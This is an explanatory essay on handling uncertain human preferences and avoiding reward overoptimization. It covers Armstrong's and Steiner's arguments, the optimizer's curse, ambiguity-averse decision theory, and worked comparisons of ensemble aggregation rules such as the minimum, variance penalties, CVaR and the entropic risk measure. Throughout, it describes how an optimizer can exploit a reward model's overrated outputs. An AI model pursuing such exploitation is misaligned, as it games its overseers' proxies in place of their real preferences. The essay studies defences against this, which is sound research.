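He proposes two ways to handle undefined preferences. One is to use meta-preferences, such as a wish for consistency, simplicity or respect for the individual. The other is to mix the possible extensions conservatively, which works because most human values have diminishing returns. In his AXRP interview, he observes that most people have no defined view of how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth, yet hardly any of their possible answers lead to a world without art or a world without people. Adding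 the natural logarithms of the competing values helps avoid such extremes. If one plan gives 9 units to one value and 1 to the other, the logarithms sum to 2.2, while a plan that gives 5 to each reaches 3.2.

The mixture fails when the extensions are exact opposites. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagined one extension in which he always wants a high bank balance, and another in which he wants a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Past that length the two rewards are $r$ and $-r$. Their average is zero for every option, and the lower of the two is $-|r|$, which favors options whose reward is close to zero under both. Armstrong calls the conservative mixture a placeholder for a fuller method, and accepts that it doesn't work with directly opposed values. In Filan's case he would discard the second extension, since nothing in Filan's behavior suggests such a reversal.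 That seems right for the bank balance, but it means the decision is made when choosing which extensions to admit, before the mixing rule is applied.

### Objections

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that he had conflated two different events. In the first, a model meets an input outside its training distribution. For example, a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may learn to tell them apart by color. A white cat is then out-of-distribution, though the classifier's features and probabilities have not changed. In the second, which is splintering in Armstrong's sense, the learning system changes its own model. The commenter thought the distinction useful for prevention, because one can guard against the first event by monitoring the environment and against the second by restricting how the system updates its concepts. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since insights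 about one case may apply to the other, and the commenter agreed that the available responses are much the same once either problem has occurred. In AXRP's interview, Armstrong puts both on a continuum that runs from a car in a new color to a revolution in physics.

The commenter's distinction still matters for an ensemble of reward models because developers normally fix the models' parameters before optimizing against them. Disagreement between the models can therefore reveal an unfamiliar input, but not a change in the concepts of the people who supplied the comparisons. For example, the idea of honor has split over the centuries into reputation, integrity, chastity and several other things. If an ensemble had been trained and frozen before such a split, its models' scores on questions of honor would still agree afterwards.

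Another commenter suggested dropping the talk of models and saying that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially in strange situations. In the trolley problem, for example, a dislike of killing one person conflicts with a wish to save several. Steiner accepted the rephrasing but did not accept that a mind is made of bargaining parts. One can model a thermostat in several ways without supposing that the models negotiate. He imagined something like ten thousand overlapping models of a person, whereas talk of inner agents suggests a couple of dozen distinct ones, and he noted that nobody resolves the trolley problem by pushing the lever each way for part of the time. Conflicts between preferences expose a weakness in the agreement reading, because they also occur in familiar situations, as when someone at breakfast wants both to eat bacon and to be slim. If an ensemble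 contains a model for each preference, a variance penalty will treat such everyday dilemmas as outside the domain.

A comment on *Goodhart: Endgame* raised the objection with the most practical weight, which is that sometimes every option is out-of-distribution because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. *Goodhart: Endgame* acknowledges that never leaving the familiar can have serious drawbacks. Penalizing disagreement also doesn't help when all the options are equally controversial. If every option has the same variance, subtracting a multiple of it doesn't change how the average ranks them, and the optimizer again favors high outliers.

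If the domain is defined by agreement, a new situation can still lie inside it, provided that the reasonable models agree about it. In AXRP's interview, Filan pointed out to Armstrong that the blockchain is longer almost every day than it has ever been. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the number of possible extensions keeps growing, but said that the number of useful and acceptable ones does not. Most new developments, like an added block, change nothing anyone cares about. Other changes divide the reasonable models whichever option one takes, and neither Armstrong nor Steiner has a worked-out method for these. Both rely on meta-preferences about how to extend the old concepts. How an AI should learn and act on those meta-preferences is one of the problems Steiner leaves open.

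## Arguments for and against weighting the pessimistic models more

Steiner defends pessimism only because he thinks no model of a person is uniquely true. If he thought one was, he would accept Bayesian averaging, which weights each model by its probability. A Bayesian can object that a proper average already avoids strange options, so pessimism isn't needed for that. Some decision theorists object instead that Steiner gives up pessimism too easily, since they defend it even when one of the models is certainly true.

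### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimates of their values are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The example comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which named the effect. As with the unfamiliar meals, a longer list of options makes the problem worse. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect is weaker when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler later found an error in their simulation of this, but the new figures they published in 2007 showed the same pattern.

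Their remedy starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for how much options of this kind tend to be worth. Bayes' rule combines the prior with each estimate, and the analyst ranks the options by the results. If the prior and the errors are both normal, an estimate $v$ becomes

$$\hat v = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \nu^2}\,(v - m)$$

where $m$ and $\tau^2$ are the mean and variance of the prior and $\nu^2$ is the variance of the noise in that estimate. Take a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 2 with noise variance 0.25 shrinks to 1.6, and an estimate of 5 with noise variance 4 shrinks to 1.0. The option that looked far better is now the worse one.

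The options change order only because their estimates have different amounts of noise. If every estimate had the same noise variance, all would shrink by the same factor, and the analyst would pick the same option with lower expectations. But an ensemble's members tend to disagree more about options far from the training data. If their disagreement is a fair measure of the noise, the correction discounts these options the most. The Bayesian reply to Steiner is therefore that someone who believes one model is true, and does the statistics properly, will already tend to stay near the data.

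An ensemble's plain average doesn't include this correction. If the members were a fair sample from a Bayesian's beliefs about the reward, their average would need no adjustment. In practice, the average counts every member that fits the data equally, however absurd its scores elsewhere. A Bayesian who thinks that hardly any meal deserves more than a 10 would give almost no weight to the one model in Steiner's example that predicts 1,000.

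Shrinkage pulls estimates toward the prior mean from both sides, so unlike pessimism, it can raise them. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, an estimate of −5 with noise variance 4 rises to −1. If a familiar option and an unfamiliar one both have estimates of −1, but the noise variance is 0.25 for the familiar one and 4 for the unfamiliar one, shrinkage raises the familiar one to −0.8 and the unfamiliar one to −0.2. It therefore favors the unfamiliar option, whereas a variance penalty would lower both estimates, and the unfamiliar one by more. A Bayesian avoids unfamiliar options only when the familiar ones are better than she expects an unfamiliar one to be.

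### What the correction assumes

With a prior variance of 100 instead of 1, the estimates of 5 and 2 become 4.8 and 2.0, and the noisy option wins again. It also wins if the analyst thinks its noise variance is 0.25 when it is really 4, because the estimate of 5 then shrinks only to 4.0, which beats the other option's 1.6. The formula also assumes that errors average zero, so it cannot remove an error that all the models share.

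If the analyst doesn't know which estimates are noisy, and reliability varies enough between options, the option with the highest estimate can predictably be the wrong choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for this result. For example, if the noise variance is 0.25 for half the options and 24 for the other half, with the same prior as before, an option with an estimate of 2 has an expected value of 0.83, but one with an estimate of 4 has an expected value of only 0.19. This is because an estimate as high as 4 almost certainly comes from the noisy half. An ensemble helps a Bayesian here by giving some indication of which scores to distrust.

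A hierarchical analysis can estimate the prior from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis. The comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* give an example. Ten boxes contain gold coins. One has an accurate label of 50. The labels on the other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. These nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5. So the true contents probably vary very little, and the estimate for the box labeled 60 shrinks to about 49.4, just below the accurate 50. Each of the nine boxes actually contains 45 coins.

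A hierarchical analysis can also let the amount of shrinkage vary. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives each experiment its own factor, which adjusts a shared variance. But the boxes were an easy case because someone had stated how the errors arose, and all nine noisy boxes were alike. *AISC team report*, from an AI safety research program, points out that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the regions where designers have data. An optimizer there has to rely on prior beliefs about how trustworthy its proxy is, which the data have tested least.

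Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, makes a related objection and withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. A Bayesian's own prior gives her no reason to expect disappointment, but the prior may be wrong, and her estimates may stay too high in a way that an outsider could correct. Strong guarantees usually require the truth to be among her hypotheses. Demski thinks a better remedy is calibration, which means checking past estimates against outcomes and removing any systematic error. This helps with common cases, but nobody can calibrate extreme values that they have rarely seen.

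### When the average is the right thing to maximize

Averaging can be justified even if none of the models is true. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the combined score must be a weighted sum of the models' scores if three conditions hold: each model ranks gambles by their expected score, the combined ranking does so too, and the combined ranking treats two gambles as equal whenever every model does. A pessimist who gives up averaging therefore has to reject at least one of these conditions.

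Scoring each outcome by the lowest score any model gives it, for example, violates the third. Suppose outcome A scores 10 under the first model and 0 under the second, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 5 under both. Each model gives a coin flip between A and B an expected score of 5, the same as getting C for certain. But A and B both have a lowest score of 0, so this rule gives the flip 0 and C 5.

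In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) asks why people find the results of averaging so alarming. He imagines a robot that can move one square left or right each turn. One candidate reward function gives 1 for every turn spent in the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn in the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1 percent to the first and 49.9 percent to the second, and cannot learn more. To maximize the expected reward, it goes left and stays there, just as it would if the first were the only candidate.

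Armstrong argues that this behavior, though it looks like a typical Goodhart failure, is optimal even by the standard of the second reward. Before anyone knows which reward will turn out more probable, each has an even chance of being the one the robot pursues, so the expected share of turns on each reward's square is half. A robot that shuttled between the two squares would spend half its time in the center and only a quarter on each square. Someone who favors the right square has reason to object only after learning the probabilities.

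Armstrong thinks people fear such results because they know things about their preferences that the example leaves out, above all that returns diminish. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. Suppose that after $n$ turns in a square, the robot's next turn there gives a reward of $1/(\log n + 1)$. After 1,000 turns on the left, another turn there gives about 0.13, while another turn in a square the robot has visited once gives 1. He shows that the best policy then returns to both squares forever, however unequal the probabilities, as long as neither is zero and the robot discounts the future. The robot still maximizes an average, and it hedges because both rewards have diminishing returns.

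He names several other conditions. The right reward has to be among the candidates, and a learning process that favors simple rewards must not give it too low a probability, which he considers the hardest condition to ensure. The candidates also need a common scale. It helps if compromises between them are available. For example, a square worth 0.7 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second has an expected reward of 0.60, against 0.501 for going left, so the robot goes there without any special rule for fairness.

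Demski worried that without such compromises a true reward $V$ can lose everything. Its weight in the average sets only the rate at which an optimizer will trade it for other rewards, and reserves no resources for it. If $V$ has a weight of 0.4, the optimizer will give up one point of $V$ for anything more than two thirds of a point of the rest. Only a weight above one half guarantees $V$ any consideration. Armstrong answered that this holds only if $V$ is roughly linear in resources, and that losses would be limited if $V$ fell steeply whenever something essential ran short. Demski agreed that more assumptions are needed, and suggested that candidates that fit the same data might overlap enough to make it hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one.

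The robot also cannot ask anyone which square they prefer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on Armstrong's post that if a system can gather information about the true reward, it will almost always do worse by optimizing the expected reward straight away.

### Pessimism when one model is true

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player chooses a bet and wins a prize if a ball drawn from the urn has the right color.

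| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow appears on both sides. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) write in their survey that such behavior violates the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's beliefs. Experiments have generally confirmed this aversion to unknown odds, called ambiguity aversion, for bets like these, but some studies find that most people prefer the unknown odds when the bets involve losses.

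Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out a theory on which these choices are consistent. A person has a set $C$ of probability distributions and values an option $f$ by its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP$$

When $C$ contains every possible mix of black and yellow, this gives the last column of the table and so both of the usual choices. The theory rests on two conditions that differ from those of ordinary expected utility. Under the first, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow could each have no chance of winning, but a player who flips a fair coin to choose between them wins with probability one third whatever the urn contains. Under the second, certainty-independence, mixing each of two options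 with the same constant outcome never reverses their order. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixing with any option, which would rule out a benefit from hedging.

Ellsberg's urn has a definite number of black balls, so one description of it is true, but the player doesn't know which. Steiner says pessimism would be a mistake in this situation, and anyone who finds the usual choices reasonable has to reject that claim. Steiner's own case is harder to fit into the theory, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's set contains different beliefs about the facts, combined with a single utility function. Applying the theory to preferences means treating "which model is right about this person" as an unknown fact, and Steiner denies that there is such a fact. His pessimism therefore has to rest on people endorsing it as a meta-preference. The theorem shows that a worst-case rule can be coherent,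 but not that people would want one applied to models of themselves.

A milder theory, smooth ambiguity aversion, is due to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. It gives each distribution $P_i$ a weight $\mu_i$ and passes its expected utility through a concave function $\phi$ before averaging:

$$V(f) = \sum_i \mu_i\, \phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[u(f)]\big)$$

Suppose a player gives weight one half to an urn with no black balls and one half to an urn with sixty. If $\phi$ is the square root, betting on black is as good as a known chance of about 0.17. The ordinary average gives one third, and the minimum gives 0. A straight-line $\phi$ makes the rule an ordinary average, and a more sharply curved one brings it closer to the minimum. The entropic rule for ensembles corresponds to an exponential $\phi$. The curve resembles Armstrong's diminishing returns, but those are a fact about what someone values,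 while $\phi$ represents caution about which model to believe.

### Objections to the pessimistic rules

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behavior that most economists would consider absurd, including an aversion to information and a sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. The urn can illustrate both. Suppose a player wins if the ball is yellow, and she has to add either red or black to her bet. Before the draw she prefers black, because "black or yellow" wins with a known chance of two thirds. Then someone draws a ball and tells her only that it isn't yellow. If she still considers every mix of balls possible, the chance of red lies between one third and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and two thirds. Red has the better worst case, so she switches to red. Economists call such a reversal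 dynamic inconsistency.

If she foresees this, she will pay not to hear the announcement, because hearing it leads her to "red or yellow", where her lowest chance of winning is one third, while without it her chance is two thirds. Someone who maximizes an ordinary average never pays to avoid free information. She could stay with black because a yellow ball would have paid her too, but by then she knows the ball isn't yellow, so this is much like basing the choice on a sunk cost.

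One reply is that she can commit to a plan before the draw. An optimizer working against a frozen ensemble is in a similar position, because it gets no new information about the reward during optimization. The objection matters more when developers collect fresh comparisons during training, or want a system to ask people what they prefer. A worst-case rule could lead such a system to avoid asking a useful question.

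Defenders can also point out that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't explain where the prior comes from. The critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methodology does not answer what makes beliefs reasonable. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011), Gilboa and Marinacci survey theories for beliefs that no single prior can express. These points don't justify the reversal at the urn, but the alternative to a pessimistic rule may be an average weighted by a prior that nobody can defend.

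A more practical problem is choosing the models, because taking the minimum lets one bad model reverse the choice favored by ten good ones. Suppose ten models give option A a score of 7 and option B a score of 3, and someone adds an eleventh that gives A a 1 and B a 2. The average is still higher for A, by 6.5 to 2.9, but the minimum is now higher for B, by 2 to 1. A bad model may push the optimizer toward unfamiliar options as easily as away from them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't help with choosing the models, because it derives the set $C$ from a person's existing choices, while a developer has to pick the models before there are any choices to derive them from. A smooth rule reduces the influence of a single bad model if that model has a low weight, but someone has to set the weights.

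In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong makes a more general case against taking a minimum. Anyone who recommends it must have some reason to think it will work, such as a known kind of disaster that the average would risk. They could instead include that disaster in the average, with estimates of how bad it is and how much would be worth giving up to avoid it. Taking a minimum ignores such trade-offs. If one essential quantity is already negative, and nothing can make the minimum worse, following the rule means sacrificing any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of improving that quantity. Armstrong admits that his argument isn't fully proven, and that people might in practice make fewer mistakes with a minimum than with an elaborate average.

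A commenter replied with the example of a vehicle crossing a field where an opponent has placed mines to hit it. If there are two paths and one mine, a driver who gives each path a one-half probability of being mined is indifferent between them, and may as well always go left. An opponent who anticipates this will put the mine on the left. A driver who plans for the worst placement flips a coin, and the opponent then can't do better than a one-half chance of hitting the vehicle. The worst-case calculation is right here because the danger depends on how the driver chooses. An optimizer searching through a reward model's errors also concentrates on the outputs that the model overrates, even though it isn't an opponent with a plan. This is a reason not to treat those errors as randomly placed.

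### Comparing scores across models

Combining models' scores requires a common scale, but models that only rank options and gambles don't provide one. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100, or adding 20 to each, doesn't change its preferences.

Reward models fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula have one advantage, which is that a one-point lead means the same probability of being chosen in every model. But this unit measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. The score gap between two dollars and one would be large because nearly everyone would take the two dollars, while the gap between two medical treatments could be near zero if people split evenly, even if each of them feels strongly about the choice.

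Suppose two models score three options as follows, with 0 as the worst score in each case.

| Option | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A has the highest average, at 5, against 3.3 for B and 0.5 for C. If we multiply the second model's scores by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, C wins with 50. If we rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, B wins with 0.6. Adding a constant to one model's scores doesn't change the winner in any of these cases.

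The minimum depends on that constant. With the scores in the table, B has the highest minimum, at 0.6. Adding 20 to the second model's scores makes every minimum come from the first model, so A wins. Subtracting 20 makes them all come from the second model, so C wins. A developer who takes the minimum therefore needs the models to share a zero as well as the common unit that averaging requires.

Normalizing means choosing the unit and the zero by a fixed procedure, such as giving every model the same range or the same variance over some set of options. In the discussion of his 2019 post, Armstrong explained the purpose: a reward with a probability of 1 percent should not count as if it were certain merely because its scores are 100 times as large. A commenter there showed that rescaling has the same effect as changing the probabilities. If two models have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and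 someone multiplies their scores by $s_1$ and $s_2$, the average ranks options as if the first model had probability

$$\frac{p_1 s_1}{p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2}$$

A model with a probability of 1 percent and scores magnified 100 times therefore counts like one with a probability just above 50 percent.

Armstrong says that none of the standard methods is ideal, but that they entirely remove the problem of rewards that win only because they are easy to push to high values. However, the result then depends on which options the developer uses to set the range. If the table also included an option D that the first model scores at −90 and the second at 0, then on a scale from 0 to 1 the first model would give A, B and C scores of 1, 0.96 and 0.9. The averages would become 0.5, 0.78 and 0.95, so C would replace B as the winner, even though nobody would choose D.

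The same thing happens at the top of the scale. Suppose a model rates ordinary outputs between 0 and 10 and one strange output at 1,000. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 over a range that includes the strange output reduces its score to 1, but the scores of ordinary outputs then differ by at most 0.01, so the model has almost no influence on choices between them. Using a range based only on ordinary outputs preserves that influence, but the strange output still scores 100 times the normal maximum.

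## The aggregation rules and how they are related

An aggregation rule combines the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that an ensemble's $k$ members give a response into the single score that the optimizer uses. The comparison below uses ten reward models and two responses to the same prompt, and assumes for now that the models' scores share a zero and a unit. All ten models score a familiar response 6. Eight score an unusual response 9, and the other two score it 1. Because the familiar response's scores have no spread, every rule below gives it a 6, and the rules differ only in how they score the unusual one.

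### Mean, minimum and penalties for disagreement

The simplest rule is the mean,

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

which gives the unusual response 7.4 and therefore prefers it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, point out that the mean is not a conservative rule, since a policy can still exploit a single member that scores a response too high.

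Worst-case aggregation takes the minimum, $\min_i r_i$, which is 1 here. It assumes that for every response at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. If that holds, the minimum doesn't overestimate it either. Coste and colleagues count it as a major advantage that this rule has no parameter to tune, but the number of members acts as one, because a larger ensemble is more likely to contain a very low score. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use an approximation for this. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is about

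$$m - c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{k - \pi/8}{k - \pi/4 + 1}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the point below which a standard normal variable falls with a given probability. The multiplier $c_k$ is about 1.2 for five members, 1.6 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. An and colleagues were training simulated robots from fixed datasets, and on one task they needed 500 members for stable learning, which makes $c_k$ about 3.

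Variance-penalized aggregation subtracts a multiple of the members' variance from their mean:

$$\bar r - \lambda s^2, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The unusual response has a variance of 11.38, so the familiar one wins if $\lambda$ is above about 0.12. Coste and colleagues divide by $k$ instead of $k-1$, which gives a variance of 10.24. The difference matters when copying $\lambda$ between papers, because with five members, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 in their formula is equivalent to 0.4 when dividing by $k-1$.

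A lower confidence bound instead subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, $\bar r - \kappa s$. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) uses this rule with an adjustable $\kappa$, while Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set $\kappa$ to 1. With $\kappa = 1$ the unusual response scores 4.03, and it loses to the familiar one for any $\kappa$ above about 0.42. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward models' uncertainty, uses the same bound as the lower end of an interval that extends up to $\bar r + \kappa s$. For the unusual response, this interval runs from 4.03 to 10.77 when $\kappa = 1$. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a person prefers the unusual response to the familiar one could then be anywhere from 12 to 99 percent.

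The two penalties behave differently when the unit changes. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. With the variance penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$, the unusual response scores 6.26 and beats the familiar one. After doubling, it scores 10.25 and loses to the familiar one's 12, although only the unit has changed. A confidence bound makes the same choice in both cases. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), which applies both penalties to a single model that estimates its own uncertainty, describes the variance penalty as particularly effective against very uncertain responses. For a given multiplier, the variance penalty is the larger of the two only where the standard deviation is above 1. A standard deviation of 0.5, for example, gives a variance of only 0.25.

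Both penalties can also lower a response's aggregate score when one member's score for it rises, which cannot happen with the mean or the minimum. Suppose one of the ten models' scores for the familiar response rises from 6 to 9 and the others stay at 6. The mean rises to 6.3 and the variance to 0.9, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the variance-penalized score falls from 6 to 5.85. A confidence bound with $\kappa = 1$ falls further, to 5.35.

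Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, which is robust to a single absurd score. In Steiner's meal example the median would be 2, and the optimizer would serve the familiar meal. But the median of the unusual response's scores is 9, which is higher than the mean, because the median ignores a minority of low scores as well as a minority of high ones.

### Low quantiles and conditional value at risk

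Another approach uses only the lower part of the distribution of scores. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard definitions, which come from finance. The value at risk at level $\alpha$ is a low quantile, the lowest score $z$ such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution lies at or below $z$. For the unusual response, it is 1 when $\alpha$ is at most 0.2 and 9 when $\alpha$ is larger, so a developer who uses the 25th percentile would miss the two low scores.

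A quantile rule doesn't require an ensemble. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) trains one reward model to predict a distribution of rewards and optimizes its lower part. However, a distribution learned this way describes how the ratings in the training data vary, which is closer to label noise than to uncertainty from lack of data.

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst half of the unusual response's scores is the two 1s and three of the 9s, so its CVaR is 5.8. As $\alpha$ goes from 1 down to 0.2, the CVaR falls smoothly from the mean to the minimum, and the familiar response ranks higher once $\alpha$ is below about 0.53.

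There is a trap in calculating it. Textbooks often define the CVaR as the average of all scores at or below the value at risk, which is correct only for continuous distributions. Here the value at risk at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 9, and averaging every score up to 9 just gives the mean again. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which applies the CVaR to a set of candidate reward functions, uses a definition by Rockafellar and Uryasev that works for any distribution:

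$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_z \left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0,\, z - r_i) \right\}$$

With $z = 9$ this gives $9 - (2 \times 8)/5 = 5.8$.

The CVaR is also the lowest expected score that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the scores, if it may not multiply any probability by more than $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary doubles the probability of a 1 from 0.2 to 0.4, and the expected score becomes $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 9 = 5.8$.

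| Rule | Setting | Unusual response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 7.4 |
| Minimum | none | 1 |
| Variance penalty | $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.71 |
| Lower confidence bound | $\kappa = 1$ | 4.03 |
| Low quantile | $\alpha = 0.2$ | 1 |
| CVaR | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 5.8 |

At these settings every rule except the mean picks the familiar response. If the scores were normally distributed, several of the rules would equal the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple would be 1.28 for the tenth percentile, 1.75 for the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, and about 1.6 for the expected minimum of ten members. Only the variance penalty would have a different form, since it grows with the square of the standard deviation.

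### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that contains the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as special cases. It also uses an adversary, but one who pays for changing the probabilities instead of facing a limit. Let $p$ be the believed distribution of a response's reward. The adversary replaces it with a distribution $Q$ and pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $p$ to do so. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

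$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score the probability $1/k$, and $Q$ gives the scores new probabilities $q_i$ that sum to 1. The adversary minimizes

$$\sum_i q_i r_i + \beta \sum_i q_i \log(k\,q_i)$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one score to another cannot change the total, so $r_i + \beta \log(k\,q_i)$ must be the same number for every $i$. This means that $q_i$ is proportional to $e^{-r_i/\beta}$, and low scores gain probability at the expense of high ones. The number that all the scores have in common is also the total itself, and because the $q_i$ sum to 1 it equals

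$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

Economists and statisticians know this as the entropic risk measure.

For the unusual response at $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the probability of a score of 1 from 20 percent to 99.9 percent, which lowers the expected score to 1.01. Adding the penalty of 1.60 for the shift gives an effective reward of 2.61.

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty prevents the adversary from shifting much probability, so the formula approaches the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the penalty is negligible, so the adversary puts nearly all the probability on the lowest score and the formula approaches the minimum. If $m$ members share the lowest score, the result for small $\beta$ is about $\min_i r_i + \beta \log(k/m)$, which is $1 + 1.61\beta$ for the unusual response.

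If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is exactly $e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, so

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions it is only the start of a series, whose later terms depend on how lopsided the distribution is and how heavy its tails are. These terms shrink quickly as $\beta$ grows and can become very large as $\beta$ decreases.

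| $\beta$ | Adversary's probability of a 1 | Exact formula | Gaussian form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| 2 | 93% | 4.08 | 4.56 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 2.61 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 1.80 | −3.98 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the Gaussian form gives the unusual response a score of −3.98, although no member scores it below 1. This happens because a normal distribution with the same variance would sometimes produce scores far below zero, and the formula includes them in the penalty. Above $\beta \approx 1.3$ the Gaussian form gives a score that is slightly too high, because the members' scores for this response are skewed toward the low end. The exact formula always gives a value between the lowest score and the mean, and raising a member's score never lowers the result.

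Hahami and colleagues suggest that the variance penalty works in practice because real ensembles' scores are reasonably symmetric, with one peak. But if the penalty is small, its success is only weak evidence of their shape. Even for the unusual response, whose scores are very lopsided, the exact formula gives 6.09 and the Gaussian form gives 6.26 at $\beta = 5$ ($\lambda = 0.1$).

The formula also offers a way to set $\lambda$ without tuning it. The usual training objective already contains a coefficient $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point, and Hahami and colleagues use the same value for the adversary. A policy that is allowed to move further from familiar outputs then also faces a heavier penalty for disagreement. They say they equate the two coefficients for simplicity; the two have distinct roles and need not be equal.

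Experiments have used values of $\lambda$ very different from $1/(2\beta)$. In some reinforcement-learning runs, Coste and colleagues combined a KL penalty of 0.01 with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, where $1/(2\beta)$ would be 50. At $\lambda = 50$, a response whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3 loses 4.5 points. The exact formula at $\beta = 0.01$ is practically the minimum, so with five members it would typically lower that response's score by only about a third of a point. Best-of-n has no KL coefficient, so the developer still has to choose a value for that method.

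### Why the Bayesian version rewards uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward without an adversary, and it comes out with the opposite sign. They imagine that each response either succeeds or fails, and that its chance of success is $e^{r/\beta}$, with the rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is 0. The trained policy is then the starting policy conditioned on success. This device, called control as inference, gives the same solution as the usual KL-penalized objective when the reward is known. When the reward is uncertain, Bayes' rule averages the chance of success over $p$, and the effective reward becomes

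$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

For a normal distribution this is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty now raises the score. At $\beta = 1$ the unusual response gets 8.78, above its mean of 7.4.

The increase comes from the assumption that success becomes exponentially more likely as the reward rises. At $\beta = 1$, a response worth 9 is about 20 times as likely to succeed as one worth 6. An 80 percent chance of being worth 9 therefore makes the unusual response about 16 times as likely to succeed as the familiar one. The 20 percent chance that it is worth only 1 lowers its likelihood of success by about 20 percent compared with a certain reward of 9, so uncertainty can add much more than it takes away. In the adversarial formula the exponent is $-r/\beta$, so low scores dominate the average. Replacing the adversary with an ally, who shifts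 probability toward high scores under the same penalty, also gives the Bayesian formula.

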